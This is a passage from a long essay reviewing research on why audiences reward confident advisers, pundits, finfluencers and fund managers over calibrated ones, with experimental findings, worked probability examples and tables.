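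An adviser may want to influence a client for the client's own good. Haran and Weisel note that people tend to give advice too little weight and their own opinions too much. Suppose a homeowner thinks a house is worth £300,000, a surveyor thinks £340,000, and the best estimate is halfway between. If the homeowner usually moves only a quarter of the way towards advice, he will settle on £310,000. A surveyor who expects this might sound surer than she is to bring him closer to £320,000. Her confidence would be overstated, but it would improve his estimate, at least until he learned to discount what she said. Moore and Bazerman see a similar ambiguity in leaders, who can defend exaggerated optimism as good for their followers when it also helps the leaders keep their positions.

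An experiment can separate experts' wish to help from their wish to be heard by paying for each. In *Confidence and Communication*, Grabova (2023) put people in groups of two experts and a decision maker. The expert who had done better on a reasoning test received correct information, and the other received information no more accurate than a coin flip. Neither knew for certain who had done better. Each could forward the information or stay silent, and all three earned more if the decision maker ended up well informed. If only the better expert spoke, the advice was always right. If both spoke, the computer passed on one message at random, and the chance of correct advice fell to 75%.

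In some of Grabova's groups, the expert whose message got through earned an extra €2. Experts in these groups spoke up more often, and their decision to speak no longer depended on how good they thought they were. Moore and Bazerman list speaking first and speaking more among the classic signals of confidence, though speaking up is not the same as stating a high probability. A small reward for attention can therefore stop such a signal from depending on what the speaker believes.

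More confidence did not always make the advice worse. Grabova gave some experts an easier test, which raised their average estimate of their chance of having beaten the other expert from about 37% to 63%. These experts spoke more, but the decision makers were no worse informed. Skilled people who would otherwise have kept quiet now contributed.

### Advice that admits uncertainty

Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people turn away from advisers who admit uncertainty. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of upcoming sports games. After making their own predictions, participants saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, one group might read only that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, while another group would also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most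 of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This pattern held whether the advice was good or bad, and whether or not participants had information about the adviser's past performance.

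Customers in the two sets of studies faced different choices, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Radzevick and Moore's. Gaertig and Simmons compared a forecast that included a range with one that gave no indication of certainty. Radzevick and Moore's buyers compared sellers who had all stated how sure they were, and chose the surest. A customer could easily trust an adviser more for giving a range and still pick the narrower of two ranges. The people in Gaertig and Simmons's studies were also choosing whether to rely on an adviser or themselves, which is closer to Radzevick and Moore's paired market than to their competitive one.

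Earlier work by the same two researchers suggests another way for a candid adviser to keep her customers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), Gaertig and Simmons found that people judge confident advisers favourably but don't mind advice that is itself uncertain. An adviser might therefore say firmly that a share has a 70% chance of rising. If customers respond more to her manner than to her number, she can be both persuasive and well calibrated. She may still lose customers to a rival who says 90% just as firmly.

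### From the laboratory to the market

The sums at stake in these experiments were small. Gaertig and Simmons's participants could earn bonuses of $0.90 to $3.50, while people choosing a fund manager may be risking their retirement savings. Larger stakes could make customers more careful, or more eager for someone who sounds sure. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) examined contestants on a game show, who sought advice more often when more money was at stake. They gave the advice more weight than people do in most laboratory studies, but on average their estimates barely improved. High stakes therefore did not make these contestants wary of advice, though the study does not show whether they would have preferred a confident adviser to a cautious one.

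Many of the participants were also students, including all of Price and Stone's and most of Grabova's. Students have little practice at hiring experts, and a more experienced buyer might know how often an adviser's "95%" turns out to be right. But many people hire a financial adviser or a surveyor only a few times in their lives, so they don't have much more practice than students do.

The short horizon could bias the results in either direction. Advisers in the weight-guessing game had at most eight rounds in which to be caught and no reputation to protect afterwards, so exaggeration was more attractive to them than it would be to someone planning a long career. But their customers learned the truth about each photograph within the session. Clients who wait five years for a result have far less evidence of an adviser's accuracy, so the tendency to avoid advisers who had been wrong, already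 weak in the game, could be even weaker among them.

The largest difference may be in how people express confidence. In most of these experiments, advisers stated it as a number, a range or a point on a scale, so customers could easily compare advisers and the outcome could prove an adviser wrong. Outside the laboratory, customers often have to judge confidence by tone, posture and a willingness to interrupt. Moore and Bazerman cite experiments in which how assertive speakers sounded was only weakly related to how confident they said they were. They also point out that such signals are easy to fake and commit the speaker to nothing. A politician who promises to "build back better" sounds confident and is less likely to be proved wrong than one who promises a specific rate of growth.

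## Experiments on when overconfidence backfires

Buyers in Radzevick and Moore's weight-guessing market tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers was stronger. In other experiments, confident people lost so much credibility after making mistakes that cautious people ended up more credible. This matches the calibration hypothesis, which predicts that confident advisers lose credibility once people can see that they were wrong. Much of the difference between these results depends on how easily people could see the mistakes.

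### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

The hypothesis comes from research on eyewitnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

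That mistake had no direct bearing on the accident, so participants probably took it as evidence about the witnesses. Suppose a juror thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful witnesses are right 98% of the time when they say "I'm certain", and careless ones are right 60% of the time when they say it. The juror should give the witness's first "certain" statement a 79% chance of being true. If it turns out to be false, the odds are 20 to 1 that she is careless, because careless witnesses make such mistakes 40% of the time and careful ones 2%. Her next "certain" statement then has only about a 62% chance of being true. If she had said "I'm not sure" about the detail she got wrong, the juror would have learned little from the mistake, since careful people also get things wrong when unsure.

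*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident. Whom participants believed in the end depended on whether a witness's confidence matched her accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone. The paper proposes that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about the particular speaker. The calibration hypothesis and the confidence heuristic therefore predict the same behaviour when there is no feedback.

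Judging calibration seems to take more skill than judging confidence or accuracy. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds and adults all gave weight to an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults marked down poorly calibrated ones.

People may also punish a confident mistake because they see it as a broken promise. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud et al., 2017) argues that listeners have reason to believe confident speakers because those speakers stake their reputations on what they say. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident person and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. In two experiments, some participants instead chose between advisers who differed in competence,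 and followed the more competent one. After giving bad advice, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one did.

Staking a reputation deters an adviser from exaggerating only if the adviser will need that reputation later. A homeowner who hires a surveyor once in ten years can do little to punish the surveyor for claiming too much certainty, unless the homeowner tells other people.

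### When feedback is free, missing or costly

*Cheap talk and credibility* tested the hypothesis on advisers, with prizes for accurate participants. In Study 1, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, they divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound ranges, received advice from someone they knew had seen a full-body photograph, and could then revise their estimates. An adviser might say she was 95% confident that a man weighed 160 to 169 pounds.

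The advisers were fictional, so Sah, Moore and MacCoun could vary confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers claimed 95% confidence on average, and unsure ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always picked the right range, and inaccurate ones always missed it by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight each time. At the end, they rated their adviser's competence, reliability and other qualities.

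Study 2 had 377 participants and five photographs. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, one group never did, and one could pay to find out. The table gives the average credibility ratings (higher is better). The last column combines accurate and inaccurate advisers because participants who never learned the adviser's accuracy could not tell them apart.

| Adviser | Study 1, free feedback | Study 2, free feedback | Study 2, no feedback |
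|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 | 3.54 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 | 3.20 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 | 3.20 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 | 3.54 |

When feedback was free, participants gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Modesty lowered an accurate adviser's rating much less, by 0.33 points in Study 1 and by a statistically insignificant 0.14 in Study 2.

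The penalty for overconfidence did not clearly extend to influence, which Sah and colleagues measured by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. For the last five photographs in Study 1, every adviser gave correct advice without stating any confidence. Participants moved 84% of the way towards the adviser's estimate if the adviser had been right earlier, and 54% if the adviser had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference. An overconfident adviser may therefore get worse reviews than a cautious one who made the same mistakes, yet influence her remaining clients' decisions about as much.

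These advisers were also unusually easy to expose. If an adviser's 95% confidence were justified and her errors were independent, the chance of her being wrong five times in a row would be about one in 3.2 million. Someone who claims 90% accuracy and achieves 70% is much harder to expose, since the earlier calculation suggests it would take about 20 forecasts.

Without feedback on accuracy, participants rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones and moved 93% of the way towards their advice, compared with 60% for unsure advisers. Whether the advice was right made no difference. Participants were still somewhat cautious in their ratings, giving confident advisers 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when they knew the advisers were right. But they moved just as far towards a confident, accurate adviser's advice with or without feedback. A survey that asks clients how much they trust their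 advisers could therefore underestimate how much the advisers influence them.

The third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. They bought feedback about 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. On average, participants bought feedback 0.63 times out of five with the confident adviser and 1.58 times with the unsure one.

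So confidence helps an adviser both because people follow her advice more and because they are less likely to find out that it was wrong. The effect that the calibration hypothesis predicts cannot protect clients who never look at the record. Clients who take "95%" at face value will understandably think they have little to learn from checking, but checking could be very informative. If an adviser who claims 95% accuracy is really right 30% of the time, she is wrong 14 times as often as her claim implies.

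Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards unsure ones. Among those who bought it, the figures were 67% and 68%. Feedback may have removed the advantage of confidence, but participants chose whether to buy it, and those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

The ratings in Study 2 allow a rough estimate of how many clients must learn the truth before overconfidence hurts an inaccurate adviser's reputation. Sounding sure gains her 0.34 points among clients who know nothing about her accuracy and loses her 0.59 points among those who know she was wrong. If a share q of clients learn the truth, she gains on average as long as

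0.34 × (1 − q) > 0.59 × q,

which is true when q is below about 37%. If 53% of clients would check an unsure adviser, as in the experiment, the threshold rises to about 40%, because more of them would catch her mistakes. Only 35% of the clients of confident advisers ever checked. The estimate assumes that people who choose not to check give the same ratings as people who can't, and in the experiment they gave lower ones. Still, a minority of careful clients may not be enough to make exaggeration a bad strategy.

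An accurate adviser could respond by showing clients her record for free. Participants who bought feedback and found that their adviser was accurate rated her 3.96, while those who had an accurate adviser but never bought feedback rated her 2.98. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers who can show they were right will gain credibility by doing so. Clients might then become suspicious of advisers who offer no record, though a new adviser would have none to show.

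Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how each stock turned out. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations. The students had no apparent financial reason to pay attention to accuracy, and the overconfident adviser exaggerated by only 15 percentage points. Both advisers were also right about 18 of the 24 stocks. Whenever they were right, the adviser who said 80% looked more accurate than the one who said 65%, so a student who judged each stock separately would have seen the overconfident adviser do better three times out of four. If this explanation is correct, people who get feedback will notice gross exaggeration but may mistake moderate exaggeration for skill.

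### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser who admits doubt avoids confident mistakes but may fear losing clients. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people's reactions depend on how she expresses that doubt. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants either forecast uncertain events after receiving advice and then rated it, or chose between two advisers. In the sports studies, the advice was always good because it came from betting markets, and the researchers varied only how the advisers expressed it.

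The table compares participants' ratings of several kinds of wording with their ratings of flat predictions such as "The Chicago Cubs will win". It draws on accounts in Chicago Booth Review and an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think..." | Lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that..." | Higher |
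| "There is about a 57% chance that..." | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that..." | About the same |
| "...are more likely to win" | No lower |
| A range for the total score | No lower |
| "...will probably win" | Lower |

Participants disliked advisers who said they were unsure, but they did not mind hearing that the event itself was uncertain. Participants may take a percentage or a range as a sign that the adviser has worked out how much doubt there is, and "I am not sure" as a sign that she hasn't. This doesn't explain why they disliked "probably" but not "more likely", so small differences in wording may matter too.

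When they had to choose, 82% to 84% of participants chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who made flat predictions. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers gain from expressing themselves confidently but not from false certainty.

The conclusion is sound for the comparison tested, but an adviser can exaggerate in other ways. Sports fans know that nobody can be certain who will win a baseball game, so a prediction stated as certain may sound naive. An adviser who raised an honest 57% to 75% would still be acknowledging uncertainty. One of the studies found that the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger, which suggests that clients might reward this kind of exaggeration.

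Later studies by Gaertig and Simmons, which added ranges to some forecasts, also leave this possibility open. In one, participants answered questions such as how many of 100 people preferred politics to sports. They chose the adviser's figure over their own 35% of the time when it had no range, and 41% of the time when it had either a 75% or a 95% range. But the two ranges expressed the same uncertainty. For example, the adviser might say there was a 75% chance that the answer was between 50 and 62, or a 95% chance that it was between 46 and 66. The study did not test whether people would notice if an adviser gave the narrower range but claimed 95% confidence in it.

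Across these studies, adding a range raised the share of people who chose the adviser's forecast by only about three percentage points. The increase came mainly from people whose own guess fell outside the range. In the study of preferences, a 95% range raised the share choosing the adviser's figure from 36% to 46% among these people, but did not raise it among people whose guess fell inside the range. The range may have helped by showing people that their own guess was implausible.

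In three of the studies, some participants also saw the adviser's earlier forecasts beside the results. In two of these, seeing the record made people four or five percentage points less likely to follow the advice, even though the adviser in one was a statistical model that predicted better than the participants did. Feedback can therefore hurt good advisers too, because clients who see an adviser's mistakes may wrongly conclude that their own guesses are better. In the third study, people who saw the record were nine percentage points more likely to follow the advice, perhaps because they had little idea of what a normal result was until they saw it.

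### Clients who distrust certainty

Palmeira and Heath's experiments found that reflective thinkers discount extreme confidence even without feedback. They measured reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. High scorers tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, whereas low scorers took it as a sign of expertise. This held whether participants judged one forecaster or chose between forecasters, in domains that included financial advice, product performance and sport.

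An adviser might therefore choose how confident to sound based on her clients. If most of them are unreflective, she will attract more clients by sounding certain, even if she puts off the rest. The market could also divide, with some advisers sounding certain and others more moderate, so that overconfident advisers would survive without winning every client.

Palmeira and Heath also found that people see an adviser as more expert when her confidence varies from one prediction to the next. She can even seem more expert after lowering her average confidence, as long as she varies it more. People are right to judge her this way if she is most confident when her evidence is strongest, but an adviser could also vary her confidence at random. The three hypothetical advisers in the table are each right 75% of the time. The last column gives each adviser's average squared error, where lower is better.

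| Adviser | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Discerning | 95% on half, 55% on half | 95% and 55% respectively | 0.148 |
| Bluffing | 95% on half, 55% on half | 75% on both | 0.228 |

The discerning adviser is the most useful, because a client can stake more on her 95% forecasts. The bluffing adviser sounds just like the discerning one but is less useful than the steady one. Her confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so a client who compared only the averages would think she was perfectly calibrated. To catch her, he would have to track the accuracy of her 95% and 55% forecasts separately. Even then, if he initially thought she was equally likely to be discerning or bluffing, he should expect to need about 19 forecasts before the odds that she was bluffing reached 20 to 1.

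### Confidence expressed without words

A client can hold an adviser to a stated confidence of "95%" more easily than to a confident tone of voice. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) used this difference to explain why earlier studies of exposed overconfidence had reached opposite results. Witnesses who stated their confidence in words and job applicants who exaggerated an important skill had lost credibility. But Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that people who showed confidence mainly through tone of voice and posture kept their standing in a group, even after the others learned how well they had really done.

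Tenney, Meikle and colleagues ran experiments in which participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisers. Some participants read descriptions of the two people, and others watched videos or met them. The confident person expressed confidence either in words or through nonverbal behaviour such as posture and tone of voice. Participants at first preferred the confident person in both cases. After learning how each person had performed, they judged the overconfident person more harshly than the cautious one if the confidence had been verbal, but still preferred the overconfident person if it had been nonverbal.

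The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. If a colleague speaks loudly and interrupts people in a meeting, nobody can tell whether she is 60% or 95% sure, or even what she is sure about. If her plan fails, she can say she never claimed it would work.

People may also find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive poor performance. To separate the two explanations, the researchers clearly tied some people's nonverbal confidence to a claim that could prove false. An enthusiastic nod in answer to a direct question, for example, is hard to deny later. Nonverbal overconfidence then did hurt people's reputations, which supports the deniability explanation.

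To judge calibration, a client therefore needs to know how sure the adviser was as well as whether she was right. If she says firmly that a fund "should do very well", the client can look up the fund's return but has no precise forecast to compare it with. He could ask for the probability that the fund will beat the market over the next three years and write down the answer, but an adviser who relies on sounding confident has good reason to avoid giving one.

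## Pundits and their audiences

Pundits, who give opinions and predictions in the media, usually don't charge their audiences. A follower who picks a bad pundit may lose only a little time, so audiences may care less about accuracy than paying clients do. Researchers can also use follower counts to observe the choices of millions of people who didn't know they were being studied, which they can't do in laboratory experiments.

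### A billion tweets about baseball

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) tested whether confident pundits are more popular. They were inspired by Jim Cramer, a television stock picker who, a week before the bank Bear Stearns collapsed, told viewers that it was fine. They studied sports predictions instead of stock picks because these are right or wrong by the end of the game, while a pundit can always say that a stock pick needs more time.

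Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected every tweet that mentioned a team's name, nickname or city, more than a billion in total. Their software searched these for sentence patterns that express a prediction, skipping negated ones such as "the bears will not destroy the dogs", and found 1.6 million predictions. They coded confidence using an existing ranking of verbs by strength, so "destroy" counted as confident and "beat" did not.

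They classed people who claimed sports expertise in their Twitter biographies as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, and as amateurs otherwise. They then estimated how follower counts varied with accuracy and confidence, controlling for the account's age and how much its owner tweeted and engaged with other users. The table shows the results, with averages taken from a Science 2.0 article about the study.

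| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra followers for predicting every game correctly | About 3.5% | About 7% |
| Extra followers for always sounding confident | Almost 17% | Almost 20% |
| Average accuracy | 47% | 45% |
| Average confidence score | 0.480 | 0.313 |

Both groups did worse than a coin flip, but this may be weak evidence about their skill. The playoffs include only a few dozen games, and when a popular team loses, thousands of pundits are wrong at once.

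The reward for confidence was modest. An amateur who always sounded confident would have almost 240 followers, compared with 200 for a similar but milder one. Price and Stone's students, by comparison, preferred the overconfident adviser by two to one. But it is also easier for a pundit to switch from "beat" to "destroy" than to predict every playoff game correctly.

Smith and Wooten concluded that the demand for confidence comes from the audience, because confidence went with at least as many extra followers for amateurs as for professionals. Television networks choose their own pundits, and a producer who likes forceful guests will put them on air more often, which may win them followers. Amateurs have no producer, and anyone can follow them at no cost to either, so their follower counts better reflect what audiences want.

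The amateur results are good evidence that networks are not the whole explanation, but networks may still contribute. Professionals sounded confident much more often than amateurs did, although confidence doesn't seem to have brought them a larger reward than it brought amateurs. Networks may hire confident people or coach people to sound confident. Amateurs may also copy what they see on television, and audiences may have learned from television how a sports expert is supposed to sound.

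### What follower counts can hide

Pundits build up followers over years, so most of these pundits' followers probably arrived before the playoffs began and can't have been responding to the predictions in the study. Smith and Wooten's results are therefore evidence about demand only if pundits behaved in the playoffs much as they had before. That is plausible for their choice of verbs, which is a matter of style, but less so for their accuracy, because a few weeks of results depend heavily on luck. The six well-known accounts that Smith and Wooten list made between 9 and 39 predictions each. The broadcaster Mike Greenberg got only two of 13 right, probably more because of bad luck than bad judgment.

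This noise could make accuracy look less important to audiences than it is. Suppose that pundits' long-run accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over 20 evenly matched games, luck alone has a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. An analysis of those games would then find only

5² / (5² + 11.2²) ≈ 1/6

of the true link between long-run accuracy and followers, so a measured effect of 3.5% could reflect a true effect of 21%. If pundits' use of confident verbs varies more widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same formula gives about three quarters, and the measured 17% would reflect a true effect of about 22%. I.e. audiences could value accuracy and confidence about equally and still produce the professionals' results. The standard deviations for accuracy and confidence are made up, but they show how much of the difference could come from measurement.

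Popularity could also make pundits more confident, rather than confidence making them more popular. Nobody assigned confidence at random, so the confident pundits may have been funnier or better known, or may have supported more popular teams. Researchers could learn more by counting followers just before and after each game. If the calibration hypothesis is right, pundits who wrote "destroy" should lose more followers when their team loses than those who used milder words.

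The verbs pundits use also make their confidence hard to measure. "The Tigers will destroy the Yankees" is more fun to read than "The Tigers will beat the Yankees", and it predicts a wide margin as well as a win. It gives no probability, so the study can show whether the Tigers won but not whether the pundit was overconfident.

Baseball audiences may also have unusually little reason to look for accurate pundits. Even the best teams lose often, so a skilled pundit can't predict much better than an unskilled one. Followers have far more to gain from checking accuracy in fields where some experts are right 90% of the time and others 50%.

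Pundits can also attract a large audience without exaggerating. The statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of winning the 2012 election, and when a television pundit criticised the forecast, Silver offered him a $1,000 charity bet at even odds. Smith and Wooten treat the offer as an example of a pundit's bravado, but Silver didn't have to exaggerate to make it, because by his own forecast the bet had an expected gain of $500. He was firm about a forecast that included uncertainty, a combination that Gaertig and Simmons's participants also liked.

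### Stock pickers and their followers

Followers of stock pickers have more reason to care about accuracy, because they may bet their savings on the advice. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) compared the skill and popularity of about 29,000 people who posted on StockTwits, a social network for investors. A finfluencer, or financial influencer, gives unsolicited investment advice on social media.

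The data included 72 million posts, which software had scored as positive, neutral or negative about a stock. The researchers compared the stock's return over the 20 trading days after each post with the return that a standard model would predict. Finfluencers did well if the stocks they praised beat the prediction and those they criticised fell short. Because luck has a large effect on such records, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation came from skill.

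An estimated 28% of finfluencers were skilled and 17% had no skill. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that an investor who followed their advice would have earned, on average, 2.3 percentage points a month less than a model of stock returns predicted.

The antiskilled finfluencers also tended to have more followers than the skilled ones. The researchers counted followers in February 2018, after the posts they had scored, so followers had had time to see how the advice turned out. Skilled finfluencers were less likely to stay active on the site in the long run, so any market selection worked against skill.

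Posting often was closely linked to popularity. A finfluencer with 1% more posts had about 0.7% more followers, so one who posted twice as much had about two thirds more. Frequent posters were also less likely to be skilled. Finfluencers with a larger share of positive posts had only slightly more followers.

These results are often relevant to arguments about overconfidence, but the study measured how often people posted and how optimistic they were, not how confident they were. Someone who posts optimistic comments all day may be less sure of each one than someone who makes a single pessimistic prediction a month. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that frequent posters may be more confident, but this can't be inferred from the number of posts.

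It is also unclear how well followers could have identified the skilled finfluencers. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that followers ignored or underused useful clues in finfluencers' posting habits, but those clues were weak. A finfluencer who was always positive when taking a side was only about four percentage points more likely to be antiskilled than one who was positive half the time. Measured performance was also noisy, with a typical standard error of 2.86 percentage points a month, so followers could hardly have told a real advantage of 1% a month from luck. Fewer than 3% of finfluencers were unambiguously skilled.

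Not every study finds that worse stock pickers are more popular. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* describes Dominik Papies and Jan Jacobsen's study of 231 YouTube channels and about 46,000 videos. The median portfolio based on a channel's recommendations trailed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 43 percentage points over a year, but neither subscriber counts nor views predicted which channels did better. The results may differ from those of the StockTwits study because the two studies covered different parts of the market. The YouTube study included only channels with at least 10,000 subscribers, whereas the median finfluencer on StockTwits had ten followers.

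Hull and Qi's *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* found that better investors had more followers on a trading platform in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden where users can see one another's real trades. The platform rates users from 0 to 3 on their returns relative to risk, and a 3 means that a user is in the top 10%. Users rated 1, 2 and 3 had 10%, 15.2% and 26.2% more followers, respectively, than users who had made no money and were rated 0.

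The difference from StockTwits is consistent with people choosing better when they can see a record. StockTwits users would have had to work out from old posts how well someone's advice had done, while users of the Nordic platform could see actual trades. But the two sites differ in many other ways, and Hull and Qi's result is only a correlation. The 100 most-followed users also weren't especially good investors. Their median rating was 1, the rating for users who had made money but were not in the top half of the platform.

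In *VideoConviction*, Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring confidence. Five annotators watched 288 YouTube videos and scored how much conviction the speaker showed in each stock recommendation, from 1 to 3, based on tone, facial expression and overall delivery. High-conviction recommendations did better than low-conviction ones, so a viewer choosing between two recommendations had some reason to prefer the more confident one. But even the high-conviction recommendations did worse than the S&P 500.

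Galarnyk and colleagues suggest that conviction may explain why people follow finfluencers who give bad advice. This is plausible, but the returns alone can't show it. Researchers would also need to know whether presenters who showed more conviction gained more subscribers than equally accurate presenters who showed less.

### Entertainment and allegiance

Audiences may want entertainment from pundits rather than accuracy. Wooten told Science 2.0 that a gambler who quietly places bets is boring, while one who shouts "It's red!" interests people. They can enjoy watching him without thinking he can predict the wheel. Sports fans could likewise enjoy a pundit who says that one team will annihilate another without believing that the pundit knows more than anyone else.

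Kakhbod and colleagues built a similar motive into a model of how finfluencers gain followers. The benefit that a follower gets from a finfluencer is

expected value of the advice + γ × visibility,

where visibility includes how active and entertaining the finfluencer is, and γ is how much followers care about it. New followers split between two finfluencers in proportion to these benefits. For example, suppose that a good finfluencer's advice is worth 3 and a bad one's is worth 1, and that followers know this. If visibility adds 1 for the good finfluencer and 4 for the bad one, the totals are 4 and 5, so the bad finfluencer gets five of every nine new followers. Having more followers then makes the bad finfluencer more visible, which attracts still more.

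Publishing both finfluencers' track records would change nothing in this example, because nobody in it mistakes bad advice for good. But it could help a lot if audiences do take confidence as a sign of accuracy.

The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), a summary of the StockTwits research, reports that "frequent, entertaining engagement" seemed to matter most for popularity. The evidence is stronger for "frequent" than for "entertaining". People who post more often reach more readers, so they could gain followers even if nobody found them entertaining.

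People may also follow pundits out of allegiance. A Tigers fan may like hearing a pundit say that the Tigers will destroy the Yankees, and a voter may prefer a commentator from the same side. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested this with American voters in *The Demand for News*. They varied whether participants believed that a news outlet was biased to the left, biased to the right or unbiased, and then measured demand for a newsletter covering its articles. People who cared only about accuracy would have avoided both kinds of bias. Right-wing voters were much less interested in the newsletter if they thought the outlet was biased to the left, but not if they thought it was biased to the right. Left-wing voters showed the opposite pattern.

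Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues found in *Opinions as Facts* that people chose opinion programmes over straight news even when they had large incentives to learn objective facts. They may have been willing to give up money for entertainment, or they may have believed that the opinion programmes would give them the facts. To tell which, researchers would have to ask viewers how much they expected to learn from each programme.

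People who choose a pundit for fun may still act on what the pundit says. Bursztyn and colleagues also studied the two most popular US opinion programmes early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one of which played down the threat. Areas where that programme was relatively more popular had more cases and deaths. On the Nordic trading platform, new users automatically followed some of its employees. Hull and Qi used this to estimate that following someone raised the overlap between the two people's holdings by 3.8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. So people copy even those they never chose for their skill, though the users in this study copied index funds and not risky investments such as leveraged products.

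Several kinds of data would help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each explanation would predict on its own, using the Tigers as an example.

| Test | Audiences treat confidence as accuracy | Audiences want entertainment | Audiences want allegiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers guess a confident pundit's accuracy for a cash prize | They guess too high | They guess about right | Their guesses don't depend on the pundit's confidence |
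| Followers see that the pundit has a poor record | Many leave | Few leave | Few leave |
| A pundit says, "There is a 95% chance that the Tigers will win" | Attracts many people | Attracts few people | Attracts Tigers fans |
| A pundit says, "The Tigers might just annihilate them" | Attracts few people | Attracts many people | Attracts Tigers fans |

The last two tests separate confidence from colourful language, two things that Smith and Wooten's verbs combine. A researcher could run them by randomly varying the wording of predictions from new accounts and counting how many people follow each account. Recording which team each person supports would show how much of the effect came from allegiance.

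Most audiences probably have more than one of these motives, so the second test may be the most useful. The share of followers who leave would show how many had cared about accuracy. The researcher would need to show followers the record, though, because they may not check it themselves. In Sah, Moore and MacCoun's experiment, most people with a confident adviser never paid to check whether the advice was right.

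## Fund managers, financial advisers and investors' money

Fund managers should find it harder than pundits to prosper on confidence alone, because funds publish their returns and dissatisfied clients can move their savings elsewhere. Researchers can track these decisions through fund flows, the money investors put into or take out of a fund.

It takes a long time to tell skill from luck by looking at returns, though. Suppose a manager is good enough to beat the market by 1 percentage point in an average year, but luck typically moves each year's result by 5 points in either direction. She would need (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years of results before her average lead was likely to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. After five years, a rival with no skill would still have a 38% chance of being ahead of her.

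Statisticians have the same difficulty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap analysis of mutual fund performance*, showed that two prominent tests of managers' skill give distorted results, partly because many funds have short records. The tests are also poor at detecting skilled managers when there are many unskilled ones.

Investors often credit fund managers for returns that took no skill. A fund that always buys small companies will probably do well in any year when small companies' shares do well. Barber, Huang and Odean (2016), in *Which Factors Matter to Investors?*, found that investors treat such gains as the manager's own achievement. *Dumb Money*, another study of fund flows, found that ordinary investors make themselves poorer in the long run by moving money between funds.

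Clients can therefore look up a manager's returns in a minute and still know little about her skill, so her writing can sway them.

### Cheerful letters and confident letters

American funds report to shareholders every six months, usually with a letter that reviews the fund's results and discusses the market. Researchers have measured both the tone of these letters, which is how good or bad the news sounds, and their certainty, which is how sure the writer sounds. The two are easy to confuse, but a manager can be certain of bad news or unsure of good news, as these invented sentences show.

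| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | "The fund will definitely recover." | "The fund may recover." |
| Negative tone | "Shares will definitely fall further." | "Shares could fall further." |

Investors who prefer both sentences in the top row are responding to tone. The confidence heuristic predicts they will prefer the left-hand column, even when the news is bad.

Hillert, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi (2025), in *Mutual Fund Shareholder Letters*, found that funds attract more money when their letters are less negative. Their 2023 working paper covers 5,489 American stock funds from 2006 to 2021 and measures tone by the share of words on a list of negative financial terms. On average, 2% of a letter's words were negative, but managers could describe similar results very differently. In December 2008, one fund that had lost 34% in six months told shareholders that "we are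 financially strong", while another that had lost 33% wrote of a "constant flow of negative news".

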